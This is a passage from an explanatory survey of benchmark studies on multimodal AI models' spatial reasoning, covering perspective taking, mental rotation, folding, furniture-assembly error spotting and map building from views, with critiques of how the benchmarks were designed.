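Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026), in *CVT-Bench*, found the same dip in models from early 2026. They gave a model one view of a scene and asked how its objects would be positioned relative to each other if the camera moved around it, without showing the new view. Suppose a red block is to the left of a blue one and closer to the camera. If the camera moves to the opposite side of the scene, the red block is to the right and further away. If the camera instead moves to the right side of the scene and faces the blocks, the red block is still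 to the left but is now further away.

Vellamcheti and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model names a wrong relation or omits a right one. On the CVT-Bench results page, GPT-5.2 scores 96 from the original viewpoint, 72 after a quarter-turn and 97 from the opposite side. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 96, 87 and 96 from the same three viewpoints. When models gave a wrong pair of relations after a quarter-turn, their answer usually matched the relations that hold from the original or opposite viewpoint. On the computer-generated scenes, 73.8% to 82.1% of the errors fit this pattern, while 4.4% to 7.9% matched an equally wrong alternative. The researchers note that this is consistent with models falling back on the easier cases, but doesn't identify what the models do internally.

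### Many scenes at once

CVT-Bench also tests whether a model can keep several scenes apart. In the basic condition, each prompt contains one scene and up to 70 questions about it. In the harder condition, each prompt contains 20 scenes, each followed by its own questions. (GPT-5.2 received only 10 scenes because its answers to 20 were cut off.) The harder condition therefore adds both other scenes and more questions.

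With images of computer-generated scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score fell from 94.2 to 68.2. GPT-5.2's fell only from 80.3 to 77.8, but with half as many scenes. The prompts used at most a third of the models' input limits, so prompt length exceeding those limits is an unlikely cause.

Vellamcheti and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemini and an open Qwen model. They first replaced the other 19 scenes with a repeated, irrelevant sentence of the same total length. On a subset of the scenes, Gemini's score recovered from 69.5 to 88.3, so the length of the prompt accounts for little of the loss. They then restored the other scenes but asked only simple questions about them, which the models could answer from a list of the objects. The two models answered 93.0% and 95.5% of these correctly, so they could still find information in the prompt. Their spatial scores recovered only in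 part, however, and Gemini's recovery was too uncertain to rely on. Having to turn many scenes in one prompt seems to cause most of the loss, but the presence of the other scenes may cause some of it.

A model's answers can be wrong but consistent, for example if they describe a mirror image of the whole scene. Vellamcheti and colleagues tested for consistency by converting all of a model's answers about a scene into one set of coordinates and checking whether any arrangement of objects could satisfy them. No arrangement can satisfy answers that put A left of B, B left of C and C left of A. On average across all models and input formats, the answers described a possible arrangement for 46.3% of the computer-generated scenes in the basic condition and 11.4% in the harder one.

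This test is strict, because one wrong answer among dozens can make a scene impossible. A model that makes more mistakes will therefore also produce fewer possible scenes. But among sets of answers with equal numbers of errors, the share of possible scenes still fell by 16.3 points. The answers conflicted more than the number of errors alone would explain, as one would expect if the models worked out each answer separately instead of using a single layout.

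The best model looks better in the basic condition. Three people who answered about 180 questions had an F1 score of 84.9 on three computer-generated scenes and 81.8 on three real rooms. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from pictures, scored 94.2 on the full computer-generated set and 82.9 on the full set of real rooms. The human sample is far too small to show that Gemini is better than people, but these results give no reason to think it is worse with a single scene.

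### Perspective tokens

Models that get other viewpoints wrong may lack information about which way people face, or they may have it and not use it. Leonard and Murray tried to find out which by changing a small open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Their test shows a figure with a sphere and a cube. The model showed egocentric bias, getting every question right when the figure faced roughly the same way as the viewer and every question wrong when the figure faced roughly the opposite way.

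They added about 700 new tokens to the model's vocabulary, mostly for horizontal and vertical positions in the picture. Eight of them stood for headings, each covering 45 degrees. The tokens do not come with the picture. Instead, the model learns to write them itself, as a kind of note about the scene, in these steps:

1. It writes the positions of the person's shoulders and hips.
2. It writes a token for the heading. In the training data, this came from the shoulders. If the right shoulder is to the right of the left one in the picture, the person has their back to the viewer. If the order is reversed, the person is facing the viewer.
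3. It uses the heading to answer the question, keeping left and right as they are in the first case and swapping them in the second.

The training set had 18,000 examples of writing the tokens. Only 400 examples followed the tokens with an answer to a question, half of them with the reasoning written out and half without. After training, the model could also answer immediately, without writing the tokens first.

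A second version recorded the position and heading of every relevant object, using labels from a program that estimates orientation. This version does not depend on shoulders, so it also works for animals and chairs.

On the questions where the figure faced the other way, the body-based tokens raised the score from 0% to between 95% and 100%, depending on how the researchers located the shoulders and hips. The second version scored 80%. Both versions also scored better on photographs and on pictures of toy figures.

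Leonard and Murray's comparison only partly supports their claim that the special tokens are necessary for the full effect. They trained other copies of the model on the same information in ordinary words. These copies scored 85% and 80% on the same questions, so words worked as well as the second kind of token. On one set of photographs, training on words led to a score of 63%, compared with 54% to 57% for the body-based tokens. These other tests had only 40 to 45 questions each, so a difference of a few points may come from one or two answers.

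As in Li and colleagues' EgoProx study, training left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, so information about which way a person faces must already have been reaching the rest of the model before training. Leonard and Murray also found units in the original model whose activity differed between figures facing towards the viewer and figures facing away. The activity of these units changed gradually with the angle, and the trained model had more of them. The statistical threshold was lenient, since about one unit in twenty would pass it by chance. Still, the two findings together make it likely that the original model had the information and did not use it.

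It is less clear that the trained model rotates anything. Shoulder positions in a flat picture mostly show whether someone faces towards or away from the viewer, and are of little help when the person is seen from the side. A model that learned only to swap left and right for people facing the viewer would do well on these tests. The version with object headings made a mistake that also suggests such a rule, treating a figure turned 120 degrees as facing the same way as the viewer and not swapping left and right. Left-or-right questions alone cannot distinguish this rule from real rotation. Doing so would require questions at quarter-turns where the correct answer is "in front" or "behind".

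## Mental rotation and other imagined changes to objects

In mental rotation, an observer imagines an object turning, usually to judge whether two shapes match. The geometry is much the same as in perspective taking, where the observer moves and the scene stays still, because a chair that turns a quarter-circle shows the same side as it would to someone who walked a quarter-circle around it the other way. Other imagined changes, such as folding a sheet of paper, have no equivalent change of viewpoint.

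### Shepard and Metzler's block figures

In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler ran the classic experiment on mental rotation. They drew figures made of ten cubes joined face to face to form an arm with three right-angled bends. Eight adults looked at pairs of these drawings and decided whether both showed the same figure. Half of the pairs showed the same figure, usually at different angles. In the other half, one figure was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation would make them match.

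The task is hard to solve by listing features when the figures are mirror images. A left glove and a right glove have the same number of fingers, with the same lengths and in the same order. Likewise, the two block figures have the same number of cubes and differ only in the direction of their bends.

People took about 1 second to recognise two figures at the same angle as the same. When one figure was 180 degrees away from the other, they took about 4 to 6 seconds, depending on the person. In between, the time rose in a straight line:

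$$T(\theta) = a + b\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the figures, $a$ is the response time when no rotation is needed, and $b$ is the extra time per degree. If someone takes 1 second at 0 degrees and 5 seconds at 180 degrees, $b$ is 4/180, or about 0.022 seconds per degree, as if they imagined the figure turning at 45 degrees per second.

Shepard and Metzler used two kinds of turn. In one, the drawing rotated on the page, like a clock hand. In the other, the figure turned in depth, which changes the drawing because some faces disappear and others come into view. People took no longer with depth turns than with turns on the page. They were probably imagining solid objects, because depth turns should have been harder if they had been comparing the drawings as flat patterns.

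### Pictures or descriptions

Many psychologists took the straight line as evidence that people hold something like a picture in mind and turn it gradually. A real object has to pass through 90 degrees on its way to 180, and the response times suggest that an imagined one does too. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) adopts this interpretation, citing brain-imaging studies in which mental rotation seemed to advance in small steps, and the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn's idea of "depictive representations", mental images that preserve an object's geometry.

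The rival view, defended most famously by Zenon Pylyshyn, is that the mind stores a description, closer to a sentence than to a picture. A block figure might be stored as "three cubes along, two up, three to the side". If the description gives each bend relative to the figure itself, it stays the same when the figure is rotated, so comparing two figures should take the same time whatever the angle between them. The straight-line rise in response time with angle counts against this simple version.

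Defenders of descriptions have other explanations for the straight line. The mind might store a description relative to the viewer and update it a few degrees at a time. People might also match the figures piece by piece and need more glances when the angle is larger. Or they might know how long a real object would take to turn and reproduce that delay. The straight line is therefore good evidence that people work in steps, taking more for larger angles, but weaker evidence about whether those steps involve a picture.

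A computer with the right coordinates can skip the steps altogether. Suppose three successive arms of a figure point in directions $a$, $b$ and $c$, each at right angles to the other two. Take the cross product of $b$ and $c$, multiply it component by component with $a$, and add up the results:

$$H = a \cdot (b \times c)$$

If the arms point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), $H$ is 1. A quarter-turn about the vertical axis changes the first two to (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and $H$ is still 1. A mirror that swaps left and right changes only the first of the original arms, to (−1, 0, 0), and $H$ becomes −1. If two figures are either identical or mirror images, comparing their values of $H$ shows which they are, and the comparison takes the same amount of work whether the figures are rotated 20 degrees apart or 180.

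*Visual serial processing deficits* proposes mental rotation as a strict test for multimodal models because such gradual changes are hard to put into words. The calculation above weakens that argument, because a model that can read each arm's direction from the drawing can do the rest in writing. The test then mostly measures how well the model recovers a solid shape from a flat picture.

The two views are also compatible. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a neural network meant to explain how a brain could do the task. One part converts a single drawing into a three-dimensional representation that the network can turn, and another uses that representation to produce a step-by-step symbolic description of the figure. In the virtual-reality experiments, people could turn the figures with a joystick.

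### Looking for the angle effect in models

Response time is uninformative for a network that answers immediately, because it performs the same number of calculations however far the shape has turned. Researchers can instead test whether errors increase with the angle. For models that reason in writing, they can also measure how much text the models produce, which is closer to a response time. A linear increase with angle in either measure would resemble the human result.

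If a model made more mistakes or wrote longer reasoning at larger angles, that would not prove that it rotates anything. A larger rotation in depth hides more of what the first drawing showed, so a network that only compared outlines would also make more mistakes. Written reasoning also gets longer when a model is unsure or checks its work. A more informative test would repeat Shepard and Metzler's comparison between rotations in the picture plane and rotations in depth at the same angle.

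Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, tested four families of vision encoders (ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) on mental rotation of block figures, text and realistic objects by training probes on the activations of each layer. The task became harder as the rotations grew more complex and as more of the object was hidden, a pattern they compare to human response times. The middle layers did better than the final ones, so a system that reads only the last layer may miss information present in earlier layers.

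The networks resemble people in which problems are hard for them. But they have a fixed number of layers, so their processing time cannot increase with the size of the rotation, and larger rotations cannot be harder because the networks turn an image for longer. Mason and colleagues suggest instead that the networks and people have similar limits on how they represent objects.

Results for full multimodal models fit the human pattern less well. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) used geometry puzzles, some of which require comparing shapes at different angles, and varied how far the shapes were turned. This hardly affected people's performance. Google's Gemini did nearly as well as people in the 90-degree condition but worse at other angles, and it did very badly when the examples appeared at random angles. Gradual rotation would not explain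 the advantage at 90 degrees, but skill with horizontal and vertical lines could, since a quarter-turn swaps the two.

Accuracy can even rise as the angle between viewpoints grows. In one of the perspective-taking tasks that Prunty and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini got 40% of the visual questions right when the two viewpoints were roughly aligned and 75% when they were roughly opposite. Its accuracy on the spatial questions stayed near chance at every angle. Another model scored between 74% and 79% throughout, with no reliable effect of angle on either kind of question. A model would be expected to show this pattern if it used a rule that works equally well at all angles and its errors came from some other source.

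### Eight benchmarks, one protocol

Mental rotation is only one of several imagined changes that models now face in tests. The widest comparison is EASI, which appeared in August 2025 under the title *Has GPT-5 Achieved Spatial Intelligence?* In the third version, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, ran leading models on eight existing benchmarks and sorted the tasks by six abilities:

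- Metric measurement is estimating sizes and distances.
- Spatial relations are the positions of objects within one view.
- Mental reconstruction is working out an object's full shape from a few views, and includes mental rotation.
- Perspective taking is reasoning across viewpoints.
- Deformation and assembly covers folding, knots and fitting parts together.
- Comprehensive reasoning combines several of these over many steps.

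The benchmarks had used different instructions and scoring rules, so Cai and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, which told it to think step by step. They also rescaled multiple-choice scores to remove the benefit of guessing. If $p$ is the share of correct answers and $r$ the share expected by chance, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{p - r}{1 - r}$$

Scores are adjusted for chance, so guessing earns 0% and a perfect performance earns 100%. With four options, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly scores (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. Averaged over the eight benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 43% and people scored 86%.

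GPT-5 did best on measurement and relations. On questions about the sizes of objects in videos, which gave credit for estimates that were close enough, it scored 73.7 and people scored 60.4. On one benchmark's questions about spatial relations, it scored 74.1 and people 73.0. People scored unusually low on that benchmark, so matching them may not show human-level ability. When asked which object in a video was nearer to another, GPT-5 scored 52 and people 93.

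The results for imagined changes were much worse. One benchmark, STARE, has questions about moving and turning flat shapes, doing the same with solid ones, folding a flat net of squares into a cube, and fitting the pieces of a tangram puzzle together. It also has a version in which the model sees pictures of the intermediate steps. These are the adjusted scores:

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with step pictures | People | People with step pictures |
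|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 33.4 | 48.0 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Solid shapes | 14.4 | 18.6 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| Cube nets | 30.6 | 46.7 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Tangrams | 44.4 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 88.0 |

The step pictures show the model some of what it would otherwise have to imagine. GPT-5's large gain on tangrams suggests that it could often judge whether pieces fitted once it saw them in place, but had trouble working out the intermediate arrangements. The pictures made little difference with solid shapes, so it must also have had trouble with the shapes themselves. When Cai and colleagues used the benchmark's own prompts and scoring, the pictures still helped GPT-5 with nets and tangrams but slightly lowered its scores on the other two tasks. The smaller GPT-5-mini also beat GPT-5 on tangrams without the pictures, 53.0 to 44.4, which is another reason not to give much weight to any one of these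 figures.

Folding tasks can also have shortcuts that don't require imagining the fold. In the paper-folding test, someone folds a sheet, punches a hole through it and asks where the holes will be when it is unfolded. If a sheet 8 centimetres wide is folded 4 centimetres from the left edge and the hole is 1 centimetre from that edge, the second hole is at 2 × 4 − 1 = 7 centimetres. Each further fold is another reflection of the same kind. Cube nets are even easier because they can be looked up in a short list, since only eleven arrangements of six squares fold into a cube. A high score on either task would therefore be weak evidence of imagined folding. GPT-5's low score on nets shows that in 2025 it was not using such rules reliably, or was misreading the squares.

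### Worse than guessing?

Cai and colleagues found it alarming that GPT-5 scored below chance on two mental reconstruction tasks, including the three-dimensional rotation task in SpatialViz-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench*, the benchmark has 1,180 computer-generated multiple-choice questions on rotation, folding, seeing inside objects and imagining motion, with three types of task for each skill. If the questions are evenly divided, each type has about 98, and guessing among four options would score between about 16% and 34% in 95% of runs. A score a little below 25% is therefore no evidence that GPT-5 was systematically getting the rotations backwards.

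The other was a task about the appearance of objects in *MMSI-Bench*, a set of 1,000 questions that six researchers wrote by hand about multiple images. The adjusted score of −1 corresponds to about 24% correct. GPT-5 got 37% with the benchmark's own prompt, which asked for the answer directly. People got 98.5%, so GPT-5 was far behind with either prompt. But the claim that it did worse than guessing depends on how the prompt is worded.

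The gap between flat and solid shapes is stronger evidence of a weakness. In SpatialViz-Bench, the best score on three-dimensional rotation was roughly 46 points below the best on two-dimensional rotation, where models came close to people or passed them. A solid object hides some of its parts from view, unlike a flat figure turning on the page. Cai and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked GPT-5 to count stacked blocks. The model reliably recognised the visible blocks but did not infer that others had to be behind or beneath them.

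These results are a year old, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Newer work has closed part of the gap in other abilities. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that SenseNova-SI, a group of models trained on large amounts of spatial data, outperformed GPT-5 on perspective taking. The four abilities the paper highlights do not include mental reconstruction or deformation and assembly, so it offers little evidence about rotation and folding.

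### Turning objects in text

Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, like Snap's text questions, states positions and directions in words, so a model can calculate the effect of each turn. Each of the 330 problems describes a square board with a few particles on it, then lists 10 to 200 actions. The board and the particles can each move one step or turn by a multiple of 90 degrees, and when the board turns, the particles turn with it. The model must then say where something is or which way it faces, either on the board or relative to something else.

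In one sample problem, a particle faces south. It moves backward one unit, which leaves its direction unchanged, and later the board turns 180 degrees. The other actions concern a different particle. If east is 0 degrees and angles increase anticlockwise, south is 270. Adding 180 gives 450, which is the same direction as 90, so the particle ends up facing north. A solver who keeps track of which actions apply to the particle can get this answer by arithmetic, without picturing the board.

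The hard part is doing this many times without a mistake. A model that got 1% of actions wrong would complete 200 of them correctly only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). GPT-5.4 scored 99% on the whole set, GPT-5 scored 74%, and gpt-5-chat, the version of GPT-5 made for quick conversation, scored 15%. Writing out intermediate steps probably accounts for much of the gap between GPT-5 and gpt-5-chat, but it is not enough by itself, because the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored about 15%. Some of the low scores may partly reflect the strict answer format, since Snorkel AI counted a question as wrong if ten attempts produced no valid answer.

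Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark, which no longer separates the best models. Its results are compatible with models being poor at mental rotation from pictures. In the same year, GPT-5 could follow most of these sequences in text but did no better than guessing at rotating solid figures in SpatialViz-Bench. As with the two versions of SPACE's rotation test, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using text instead of pictures, because the text problems also use a flat board and only quarter-turns.

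### Spotting mistakes in furniture

To assemble furniture, a builder has to match a line drawing to a real part, mentally rotate either one, and picture how the part will sit once attached. In *IKEA-Bench*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) focused on the matching, testing whether 19 models could match wordless diagrams to video of 29 products.

*Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of real assemblies and multiple-choice questions about which parts touch, which connection was made first and which piece is which later in the video. People got more than 94% right and the best of about two dozen AI systems got about 41%, according to a summary by the radio station 101.5 The Fox, *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. GPT-5 was among the systems tested. A model must also follow the pieces through the video, so a wrong answer need not mean that it misjudged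 a shape.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 have done much better on still photographs. On 23 September, the research organisation Epoch AI released results from its Furniture Assembly Benchmark, for which researchers assembled three IKEA products with some deliberate mistakes. Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η AI να συναρμολογήσει ένα έπιπλο IKEA;* reports that the researchers had first tried following instructions from models, often with chaotic results. In the benchmark, the model instead receives a photograph of a half-built piece, the official manual, a tool for enlarging parts of the image and a Python interpreter, and has to determine whether anything is wrong. To earn credit for spotting a mistake, it must identify the faulty step and roughly describe the problem.

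IT之家 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.1 70% and Claude Opus 5 61%. The leading model of November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 28%. The test had only 60 photographs, so a model with a true success rate of 80% could easily score anywhere from 70% to 90%. The difference between the top two models is six photographs and may be due to chance, but the rise from 28% to 80% is far too large to be explained that way.

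Part of the rise may come from better judgement about when to report a mistake. Gemini and Qwen models almost always answered as if there were one, while earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models often reported none. Correcting either tendency can raise a model's score without making it any better at imagining shapes, though the gain is limited because the model must also name the right step.

Epoch AI's researchers think the results suggest that models have the spatial reasoning needed for mechanical maintenance. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quotes them cautioning that 60 photographs of three assemblies make it hard to know how far the results extend to other physical tasks. Xataka adds that checking someone else's work is different from planning and carrying out the assembly. A model can sometimes catch a reversed panel by noticing that a row of holes is on the wrong edge, which requires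 matching the photograph to the manual but little mental rotation.

The models' scores depended most on how subtle the mistake was, the camera angle and how far the assembly had continued afterwards. They had no clear connection with IKEA's rating of the product's complexity. Camera angle would matter if the task involved mental rotation, but an awkward angle can also hide the faulty part. To separate these explanations, researchers could photograph the same mistake from a series of angles, each a measured rotation from the view in the manual's drawing, while keeping the mistake visible in every photograph.

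## Building a map from partial views

A model that maps a flat from photographs or video has to combine several views, because no single view shows every object. It has to recognise which objects appear in more than one view, estimate how the camera moved between views, and place all the objects in one layout.

### Joining two views

Suppose a camera at (0, 0) on a map faces north. Its photograph shows a lamp 4 metres straight ahead, and a chair 4 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, so the lamp is at (0, 4) and the chair at (2, 4). A second photograph, from an unknown position, shows the chair 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, the lamp 5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, and a stool 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left.

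The two shared objects are enough to locate the second camera. On the map, the lamp is 2 metres west of the chair. In the second photograph, the lamp is 2 metres beyond the chair, so "ahead" must be west and "right" must be north. The chair is then 3 metres west and 1 metre north of the second camera, which puts that camera at (5, 3). The stool is 4 metres west and 4 metres south of the second camera, at (1, −1), and neither photograph alone shows that this is just behind where the first camera stood.

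One shared object would not have been enough to fix the camera's position and heading, because the object's distance and direction give two measurements and the camera has three unknowns (two coordinates and a heading). The camera could have stood anywhere on a circle around the object.

If a model confuses two identical chairs when matching two photographs of a room, it misplaces everything in the second photograph. If it gets the camera's heading wrong by 10 degrees, it places an object 6 metres from the camera about 1 metre from its true position. Views that share no objects can only be joined through other views, and each join adds error. The map therefore tends to show the relative positions of neighbouring objects more accurately than those of objects far apart.

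### Apple's SPACE, 2024

SPACE, which Apple published in 2024, is a useful baseline for later tests. Ramakrishnan and colleagues took ten floor layouts from earlier research, including Tolman's, and built three virtual environments from each, with pictures on the walls as landmarks. A model watched a walkthrough of an environment and then did five tasks. It had to say in which direction one landmark lay from another, estimate distances between landmarks, pick the correct map out of four, retrace the route it had seen, and find a shortcut after a walkthrough full of detours. (Here the researchers chose the walkthrough; in other tests, the model decides where to look.)

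They presented the environments in three ways: as a series of first-person images, as simple bird's-eye pictures that each show a 2.5-metre square around the current position, and as the same bird's-eye views in grids of characters. Even the bird's-eye versions show only part of the environment at a time, so the model still has to join the pieces, but it doesn't have to work out depth or perspective.

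The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, with human scores in brackets. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would average 25%. The last two rows give SPL multiplied by 100, and choosing actions at random scores 0.

| Task | First-person images | Bird's-eye pictures | Bird's-eye text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 32.0 (82.8) | 29.5 (82.9) | 28.7 (66.7) |
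| Distance | 36.5 (83.2) | 31.9 (82.5) | 33.3 (76.5) |
| Picking the right map | 33.3 (96.6) | 33.3 (100.0) | 46.7 (66.7) |
| Retracing the route | 6.6 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
| Finding a shortcut | 6.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |

GPT-4o was close to chance on directions in all three versions. The 29 human volunteers did the multiple-choice tasks at home. The last two rows have no human scores because the researchers could only have given the volunteers the navigation tasks in person.

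The low shortcut scores are not enough to show that a model had no cognitive map, because the retracing scores were low too. The route in the retracing task was always the shortest one, so an agent that remembered and repeated it would have scored 100. GPT-4o scored 6.6 from first-person images and 27.5 from text. On the shortcut task, an agent that copied a detour three times as long as the shortcut would have scored 33, more than any model scored. The models were therefore failing at something that needs no map, such as remembering the route or carrying it out one action at a time.

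SPACE also has ten tasks based on psychologists' paper-and-pencil tests, including the rotation test. With pictures of Shepard and Metzler's block figures, GPT-4o did best of the models, at 33.3%, while people scored 78.5%. With flat patterns of characters, GPT-4o scored 41.9% and people 90.0%. The perspective-taking task is to imagine standing beside one object, facing a second, and to say in which direction a third lies. From pictures, no model scored above 28.0%, while people scored 80.0%. From text, GPT-4V scored 67.5%, GPT-4o 55.5% and people 75.0%.

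Models did much better on some of the other tests. On a text version of a search task, where the model had to locate particular characters in a grid, GPT-4o scored 98.8%, slightly higher than people. On a memory task that involved repeating the order in which a series of blocks lit up, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.5% with text but 56.5% with pictures.

### Did the models understand the pictures?

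A model that misreads its input will fail a spatial test regardless of its spatial ability, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4V simpler questions about the same images and grids. GPT-4o named the landmark in a first-person image every time, and correctly said whether it was in the left half of the image 84.0% of the time. In the perspective-taking pictures, it listed the objects correctly 99.6% of the time and correctly judged left and right within the picture 89.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models mostly understood the inputs and failed because they lacked spatial cognition.

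This seems right for the bird's-eye text, where GPT-4o averaged 90.9% on questions about what each grid contained but was near chance on directions. The conclusion is less secure for the first-person images, because the models often failed another question in the same check. They saw two consecutive frames from a walkthrough and had to say what had happened between them: a step forward, a left turn, a right turn or nothing. GPT-4o was right 59.3% of the time and GPT-4V 48.0%.

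The second step in joining views is estimating how the camera moved, and errors build up quickly. If a model gets each movement right 59.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right about once in 190 attempts. The walkthroughs had 61 to 240 frames, and the models received only every second one, so the camera could move twice between consecutive images. GPT-4o could have failed from first-person images because it did not know how the camera had moved, even if it was able to assemble a layout.

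There is a similar doubt about the results on the perspective-taking pictures. A model can tell that a bat is left of a book without knowing exactly where either one is, but it needs their exact positions to work out the angle between them. The text version gives exact rows and columns, which may be why both OpenAI models did so much better on it.

### Remembering a room from video

Virtual corridors with pictures on the walls are unlike most of what models see in training. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses 288 real videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories. Its benchmark, VSI-Bench, has more than 5,000 questions about these videos, divided into eight tasks. Four cover the arrangement of the room: how many chairs it has, which object is nearer to another, what direction something is in, and how to get from one place to another. Three require measurements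 of objects, rooms or distances, and the last covers the order in which objects appeared.

Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, but measurement answers can earn partial credit. The score is the share of ten error limits that the answer meets. The limits run from 50% of the true value down to 5%, in steps of 5 points. An estimate that is 22% off meets six of the ten limits and scores 60%.

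People averaged 79%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. People scored 94% to 100% on arrangement and order of appearance, but their lead over the model was much smaller on measurements. Yang and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain 163 of its wrong answers and classified the mistakes by hand. About 71% were spatial, such as a wrong distance or a failure to convert the camera's view into a layout. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. Asked which way to turn after walking from the door to the bed, the model answered "right", following the camera's movement, but the correct turn was left.

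An explanation the model gives after answering may not describe how it reached the answer, so the 71% is a rough guide to where the difficulty lies.

Yang and colleagues also had models map the room by assigning each object to a cell in a grid. The positions were fairly accurate for objects close together and poor for objects far apart. They describe this as a strong local model of the world and a weak global one.

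The pattern could come from a model that joins views but accumulates errors as it does so, as in the lamp and chair example. It could also come from a model that reads single frames well but has little ability to connect them. Such a model could still correctly place objects that are close together, because they often appear in the same frame.

Drawing the map before answering improved the model's answers about distance. Three standard methods of prompting the model to reason in words, including telling it to think step by step, did not improve its overall score.

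### Scoring well without the video

VSI-Bench generates most of its questions from templates, which has left patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could gain from such patterns. They divided the benchmark's questions into five parts. For each part, they trained Qwen2-7B, a small text-only model, on the questions and answers in the other four, then tested it on that part.

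A model that never saw a video scored 24.7 without training and 42.7 with it, so it could not simply guess the answers from general knowledge but could learn to guess them. This learning does not require the test's own answers, because training questions built from the same templates have the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small video model, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent spatial progress was possible without seeing the video.

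Another weakness of object measurement tests is that a model that knows an object's usual size can answer without using the visual input. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size. In 2025, GPT-5 outperformed people at estimating object sizes on VSI-Bench, but knowledge of standard sizes may account for much of its lead.

Brown and colleagues used filters written for each task to remove 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, and released the rest as VSI-Bench-Debiased. On this version, the trained LLaVA model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random did not widen the gap between the two scores, so the filters were removing questions the model could answer without video. Some patterns that help it do this must remain, since training still raised the score without video from 20.3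 to 32.0. The filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

MindCube, by Qineng Wang and colleagues, uses small sets of photographs instead of video. Its questions are about parts of the scene that a model can locate only by combining the photographs. About 18,000 of its roughly 21,000 questions are of a single type, so Cai and colleagues used a smaller, more balanced selection of 1,050 when they compared models on eight benchmarks. In 2025, GPT-5 had the best score on every benchmark except MindCube, so the strongest model on spatial tasks in general was not the strongest at combining a few views.

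### Writing the map down first

If models have trouble holding a layout together, writing it down before answering might help. *Unleashing Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a prompt called TRACE that asks for more detail than Yang and colleagues' grid. The model writes three things:

1. It describes the shape of the room and chooses axes, with the starting point at (0, 0) and one axis along the most obvious straight line, such as a wall.
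2. It lists where the camera was at each stage of the video and which of eight directions it faced.
3. It lists every object separately, with its appearance, the time it first came into view, its estimated position in metres and what it is near.

The model answers only after doing this. The list of camera positions makes the second step of joining views explicit, and the description of each object is meant to stop the model from counting the same chair twice.

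These are the average scores on VSI-Bench for three models with different prompts:

| Prompt | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 52.6 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| Think step by step | 53.7 | 29.8 | 37.5 |
| Explore several lines of reasoning | 58.9 | 38.1 | 39.1 |
| Solve simpler sub-problems first | 59.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 |
| Draw a grid map first | 59.7 | 35.5 | 36.9 |
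| TRACE | 60.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

With Gemini 3 Pro, the grid added 7.1 points and TRACE added 7.5, but a prompt that only breaks the question into smaller ones, without asking for any layout, added 6.9. Most of the gain could therefore come from working in an organised way rather than from the map. The results for single tasks are consistent with this. TRACE raised Gemini's score on object sizes from 67.1 to 73.9, although an object's size does not depend on its position. On relative direction, where a layout should matter a great deal, TRACE raised the score from 50.5 to 61.7, but solving sub-problems raised it to 60.4.

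The strongest evidence for drawing a grid comes from estimating distances. Gemini's score on distances in metres rose from 32.6 to 41.4 with the grid, slightly above the 40.7 it reached by solving sub-problems and further above the 38.8 it reached with TRACE. The grid added about one point on questions about which object was nearer to another.

The grid lowered the scores of both open models, Qwen and MiMo. To write a map, a model must match objects and track the camera, as it must to answer the question. If it does this badly, it then reasons from a wrong map. TRACE, however, raised their scores by 3.1 and 1.6 points. On a second benchmark, where the model receives its views a few at a time, TRACE raised Gemini's score from 59.2 to 60.4 and the grid lowered it to 59.0. The benchmark has only 1,396 questions, so neither change is distinguishable from chance.

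### Floor plans from photographs

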